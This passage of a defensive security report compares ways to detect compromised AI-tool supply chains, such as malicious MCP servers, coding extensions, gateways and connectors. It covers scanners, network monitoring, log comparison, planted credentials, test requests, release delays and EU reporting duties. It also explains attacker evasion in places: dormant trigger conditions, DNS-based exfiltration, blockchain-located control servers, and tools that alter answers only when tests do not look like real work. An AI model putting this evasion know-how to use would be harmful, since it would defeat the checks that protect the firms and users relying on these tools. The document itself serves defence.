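Scanners had the best results among the cases in the table, and they have been fast in other cases too. Socket flagged a malicious version of jscrambler, a build tool, six minutes after its release on 11 July 2026. Jscrambler is not an AI tool, but the malware searched the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI tools for keys. StepSecurity says it detected a compromise of four packages connected with the software company SAP within minutes of the first malicious release. The scanning companies reported these successes themselves, and their reports don't show how often scanners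 miss a compromise.

A scanner needs a file to inspect. It could have inspected postmark-mcp, Cline, LiteLLM and Tensorlake on their public registries. A scanner that followed only Anthropic's official releases would have missed the altered Claude Code extension. The Drift intruders sent customers no file to scan.

Some malware also stays inactive while a scanner runs it. The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026) describes three malicious versions of a general-purpose npm package. Version 12.0.1 did nothing unless it was running in one particular project. A scanner that only ran it in an ordinary test environment would have passed it, but researchers could still find the condition by reading the code.

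The node-ipc compromise also had warning signs outside the code. The account that published the malicious versions had never published the package before, and the previous update was 21 months old. A scanner can detect such signs even when it can't interpret the code.

### Watching the machine and its network traffic

The altered Claude Code extension should have been easy to detect through monitoring. It planted a login key and startup programs, and it retried its connection to the attacker's server about every 60 seconds. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends alerts for unexpected login keys, new startup programs and editors that open network tunnels. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that monitoring should catch a coding extension planting login keys "in seconds". The extension still stayed on the marketplace for 11 hours, so either few affected machines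 had such monitoring or the alerts took hours to reach someone who could act.

StepSecurity's network monitoring also detected the jscrambler malware contacting two fixed addresses and the Tor network. The compromised LiteLLM release sent stolen data to an address that resembled the project's own, so a person skimming a log might have missed it. A rule that let the gateway contact only its model providers and other approved services would have blocked the transfer.

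Attackers can hide their traffic from some of these checks. The node-ipc malware could disguise stolen data as DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. It sent these queries straight to the attacker's server, so a company that logged only the queries passing through its own DNS servers would have had no record of them. The Tensorlake malware could find its control server through a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, according to Mishcon de Reya, so the attackers could move the server without releasing a new package, and a list of blocked addresses would soon be out of date.

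Watching the firm's own network would not have exposed Drift or postmark-mcp, because in both cases the stolen data left from another company's servers.

### Comparing two sets of records

Postmark's delivery records would have exposed postmark-mcp from the first email it copied. If the accounts assistant asked the tool to send 40 reminders in a day, the assistant's log would list 40 recipients, while Postmark's would list 80. A program could compare the two logs every night, and nobody would need to know about the attack to write it. The program would have to fetch the records directly from Postmark, because a compromised tool could hide the extra deliveries.

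The same method might have worked for Drift, but only with the vendor's help. A customer could see every query Salesforce had received under Drift's account, but only Drift could identify the ones its own software had made, and any others would have been suspicious.

Comparing records would do little to detect the malware in LiteLLM, Tensorlake or the Claude Code extension, because the malware stole data outside the tools' normal work. It can also miss a connector that returns a false invoice. The accounting system's log may show that the connector read invoice 812, and the assistant's log may show that the assistant received invoice 812, even if the account number changed in between. To catch the change, the firm would also have to compare the invoice's contents.

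### Planted credentials

A firm can plant fake credentials that set off an alarm when anyone tries to use them, as Liu and colleagues did with the Amazon keys they passed through routers. This method would have suited the Drift compromise, in which the intruders searched customers' support cases for Amazon keys. A customer could have put a fake key in an old case. If the intruders had tried it, the alarm would have warned the customer without anyone having to spot a suspicious query among thousands of normal ones. Thieves often try stolen keys quickly, and Thoughtworks cites the security firm Wiz, which found that attackers used credentials stolen through tools such as Trivy and LiteLLM within hours.

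A thief may use only some of the stolen keys, so it helps to plant several. If the thief has a 10% chance of trying each key, one planted key gives a 10% chance of an alarm, and ten give about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). A firm can also give each tool a different planted key, so that an alarm shows which tool leaked the key.

By the time a planted key triggers an alert, though, the thief probably has the real credentials too. Planted keys also don't detect false answers. To catch postmark-mcp this way, the firm would have had to send an email containing a bait link or password, and the thief would have had to use it.

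### Test requests

A firm can send a tool requests whose correct answers it already knows. If the tool alters a share p of its answers at random, the chance that n tests include at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1%, 100 tests give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Three hundred tests give about 95%.

| How often the tool alters a test answer | 100 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
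| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| Never, because the tests don't trigger it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the tester recognises every altered answer. If the tester recognises only half of them, 300 tests have a 78% chance of detecting a 1% rate, and reaching 95% takes about 600 tests.

The tool also keeps handling real requests in the meantime. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 real requests and 10 tests a day to a tool that alters 1% of its answers to both. The firm will receive an altered test answer every ten days on average, and in that time the tool will have altered about 100 real answers.

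The last row of the table is the most worrying. A tool might wait for a set number of requests, as one router in Liu and colleagues' study did, or alter answers only when a request contains a real credential or is part of a long session. To catch such a tool, tests should resemble real work, with planted credentials and long conversations, and come from the firm's normal account. Even so, if only one test in ten meets the tool's condition and the tool then alters 1% of answers, only 1 test in 1,000 would get an altered answer, and the firm would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

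The tester also has to look in the right place. A single test email sent through postmark-mcp would have revealed the compromise in Postmark's delivery records, but the tool's own confirmations would not have shown it, however many emails were sent.

### Asking two independent tools

A firm can send its real requests to two tools and compare the results, instead of preparing questions with known answers. The accounts office could fetch each invoice again through a connector made by another company. If the two account numbers differed, the office's software would stop the reminder. This works even if a compromised tool returns false results only for real requests, provided the attacker can't control both tools.

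But the second connector also needs access to the accounting system. If each connector has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 2%. The firm is therefore much less likely to accept a false account number, but almost twice as likely to have its invoices stolen. The connectors may also share a library or a cloud host, which would raise the chance of both being compromised above 0.01%.

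Comparing the outputs of two tools works best for exact facts such as prices and account numbers. Two uncompromised tools will summarize the same contract differently, so a simple comparison would raise constant false alarms. The method also doesn't suit actions such as sending reminders, since few firms want each one sent twice. It would not have exposed any of the thefts in the table, because no one reported a false answer in any of them.

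### Waiting before installing a new release

A firm can set its package installers to ignore releases younger than a certain age, in the hope that someone will expose any malicious release first. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of Cline and LiteLLM, and Tensorlake's if it was available for only a few hours. JFrog's *shai hulud here we go again* claims that customers who delayed installing new releases were "fully protected" from another Shai-Hulud attack, because every malicious package in that attack was flagged within 24 hours. JFrog sells this protection, but its reasoning is sound for attacks that defenders discover within the waiting period.

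The malicious versions of postmark-mcp were available for about eight days, so avoiding them would have required a longer wait. A three-day wait would only have delayed the harm, while a seven-day wait would have left at most about a day of exposure. The doctored Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, so even a two-week wait would not have kept them out.

The installer also has to measure the age of the code itself, because a version label like those Trivy's attackers moved can be years old while the code behind it is minutes old. Cursor's editor would have had a similar problem if it had taken the extension's release date from the cache that the attacker controlled.

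The usual objection to waiting is that somebody has to install a release first, so if everybody waits a week, a malicious release may do its damage a week later. Supporters reply that scanners inspect new releases without waiting, as Socket did with Tensorlake. The four cases with named finders support both sides. Automated analysis found postmark-mcp and Tensorlake, but FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM compromise on a machine already running it, and Phorion reportedly noticed the extension's activity on users' computers. Scanners might have caught those two later, but nobody knows how much later. Waiting is therefore safer if security companies also run new releases on decoy machines from the first day.

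Attackers can also adapt by making their code do nothing for two weeks after a release. A scanner that only runs the code briefly will miss it, but one that reads the code may still catch it.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Thoughtworks recommends a short review window with a faster path for verified urgent patches. Verification is essential because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

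A waiting period does not protect customers of hosted tools, because they have no release to hold back. When the operator of the invoice connector changes its code, the accounts office gets the new behaviour with its next request. The operator could wait before updating its own dependencies, and the firm could ask for this in the contract, but the firm would struggle to check that the operator had waited. A careful operator can still lose its customers' tokens, as Drift did.

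### Warnings that reach the right people

After the attack on the Claude Code extension, Cursor planned to contact affected users directly. Makers of free packages can rarely do this, because anyone can download a package from npm or PyPI without giving a name. Their users depend on public notices, and someone who has the package only as a transitive dependency may not realise that a notice concerns them.

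The first warning can also be wrong. Phorion initially named Open VSX as the source of the altered extension and listed one affected version. On 31 October it corrected the source to Cursor's marketplace and added a second version, menow.fr reports. That correction removes the main evidence that Open VSX carried the malware. Before the correction, someone who checked only for the first version could have wrongly concluded that their machine was safe.

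An automatic update can create the same false confidence. A newer version of the extension soon replaced the malicious ones, but it didn't remove the attacker's login key or startup programs. Menow.fr therefore advises companies to check which versions they installed in the past, since the current one may be harmless.

The malware in the Tensorlake compromise checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and it could delete the user's files if the owner cancelled the token. Following the common advice to cancel stolen tokens immediately could therefore have made the damage worse. Antipov reports that researchers advised victims to isolate the machine and remove the monitoring program first, then replace their credentials from a clean device.

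### Legal duties to warn

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report serious security problems in their products. The adopted text applies these reporting rules from 11 September 2026 and most of the law's other rules from 11 December 2027. The rules cover software that a company supplies on the EU market in the course of business, including products already on sale. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it has to:

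1. send an early warning to the responsible national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, in the case of a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification, in the case of an incident.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what has happened and what they can do. The law sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in good time, the national team may do so.

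An incident counts as severe if it can lead to malicious code running on users' systems. Under the adopted timetable, the duties would therefore plausibly cover the Tensorlake release and the altered Claude Code extension, but not the four earlier cases in the table. They would do little about a package like postmark-mcp, whose developer was the attacker. The manufacturers' duties also don't cover free open-source projects that nobody runs as a business.

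The law covers only some hosted tools. It covers a remote service if the manufacturer of a product designed the service, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product can't perform one of its functions without that service. A company that sells a desktop assistant would have to report an incident in the server that its assistant depends on. The law probably wouldn't cover the accounts office's connector, which is a stand-alone web service from a separate company.

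Two other EU laws may fill some of this gap. The NIS2 directive covers many medium-sized and large cloud providers, which must report significant incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, inform their customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a connector operator that handles personal data for the firm must tell the firm about a breach "without undue delay". The firm then normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Unauthorised changes to personal data can count as a breach, so a hijacked connector that altered customers' records could trigger this duty even if nobody stole any data.

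These deadlines are too long to stop people from installing a malicious release. The Cline, LiteLLM and Claude Code extension releases were all gone within 12 hours, half the time allowed for an early warning. The notices are more useful afterwards, when users have to find affected machines and replace their keys. All the deadlines also run only from when the company learns of the problem, so the operator of a silently compromised connector has nothing to report until somebody discovers the intruder.
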